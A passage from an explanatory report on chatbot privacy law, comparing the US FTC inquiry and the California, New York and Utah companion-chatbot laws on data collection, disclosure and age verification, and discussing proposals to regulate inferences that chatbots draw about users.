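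Such studies usually end in a staff report, often after years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The report was still forthcoming on 23 June 2026, according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told them that the report could give lawmakers evidence in a debate that relies on anecdotes, and that it would inform enforcement. The inquiry itself does not restrict companies from asking for personal information, keeping it or selling it.

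Three advocacy groups filed a complaint about Replika with the FTC in January 2025, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*.

### Chatbot laws in California, New York and Utah

The table shows what the chatbot law in each of these states does about personal information.

| Law | Asking | Keeping | Selling or sharing | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
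| California, SB 243 | No limit | No limit | No limit | The operator must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human |
| New York, companion law | No limit | No limit | No limit | The operator must say so at the start, though at most once a day, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| Utah, HB 452 | No limit | No limit | Banned for users' messages and identifiable health information, with exceptions | The supplier must say so before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks |

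California's law took effect in January 2026. It also requires a published procedure for handling suicidal remarks, and break reminders for users known to be minors. Users can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. But they can sue only over violations of the law, and it doesn't prohibit asking too many personal questions. The state's general privacy law does more, requiring the larger companies it covers to collect only what is reasonably necessary and letting people delete their data and opt out of its sale.

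New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that remembers earlier sessions and asks unprompted questions about emotions. These features could make gradual elicitation possible, but they only determine which products the law covers. Operators of those products must tell users that they are talking to an AI and have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. An operator might escape the law by switching off the unprompted questions, which would help privacy but also remove the protection for people in crisis.

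Utah's law, in force since May 2025, is the only one of the three that makes the answers less valuable to the company. It bans most sales of what people type and forbids suppliers to use it to choose or tailor advertisements, except those for the chatbot itself. However, the law covers only mental health chatbots, defined as those that hold conversations resembling therapy and that people could reasonably expect to treat or help manage a condition. A chatbot sold as a girlfriend probably isn't covered, even if the user talks to it mostly about depression.

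All three laws require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, but it is doubtful that this makes people more careful. In the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, believing that the listener was a computer made people less afraid to reveal things about themselves, though the experiment Dolan described suggested the opposite.

More state laws are coming. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that differing state rules would be hard to comply with. Ambrose also opposes age verification, a common feature of these bills. Age verification creates a privacy risk because users may have to give a companion app an identity document or a photograph of their face. The Reddit users whom Azam and colleagues studied objected to providing either.

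### Should the law regulate inference?

Rules on data collection don't deal well with facts that a chatbot infers but the user never stated. In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, Chesterman (2026) proposes supplementing these rules with "inference protection". A regulator would ask whether a system had drawn sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the person's behaviour. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), makes a more detailed proposal. Before making high-risk inferences, a company would have to justify why the data were an acceptable basis, why the inference was relevant to its purpose, and whether the method was reliable. People could then challenge the inference.

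Existing law covers part of this. The EU ruling on indirect data applies to some sensitive inferences, and California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

The main objection is that an assistant has to make inferences to be useful. If the woman mentions her night shift and asks for supper ideas, a good assistant works out that she needs something her son can eat without her. An assistant that had to justify each inference would be tiresome, and one that avoided making them would give everybody the same advice.

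Safety rules also require companies to infer things about their users. California and New York require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, which users may express only indirectly. The Garante criticised Replika because its software missed clear signs in conversation that a user was under 18 unless the user said so. To satisfy the regulator, Luka would have to infer more about its users' ages.

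Chesterman's questions about need and use allow for these cases. Inferring that someone is lonely in order to suggest a local choir is different from inferring it in order to time a subscription offer, even though both start from the same messages. Rules would be easier to enforce for inferences that a company writes down, such as profiles, memory notes and risk scores like the ones in the Character.AI sale. But a model can also make an inference while composing a reply without recording it separately, so an inspector would have only the reply to examine.
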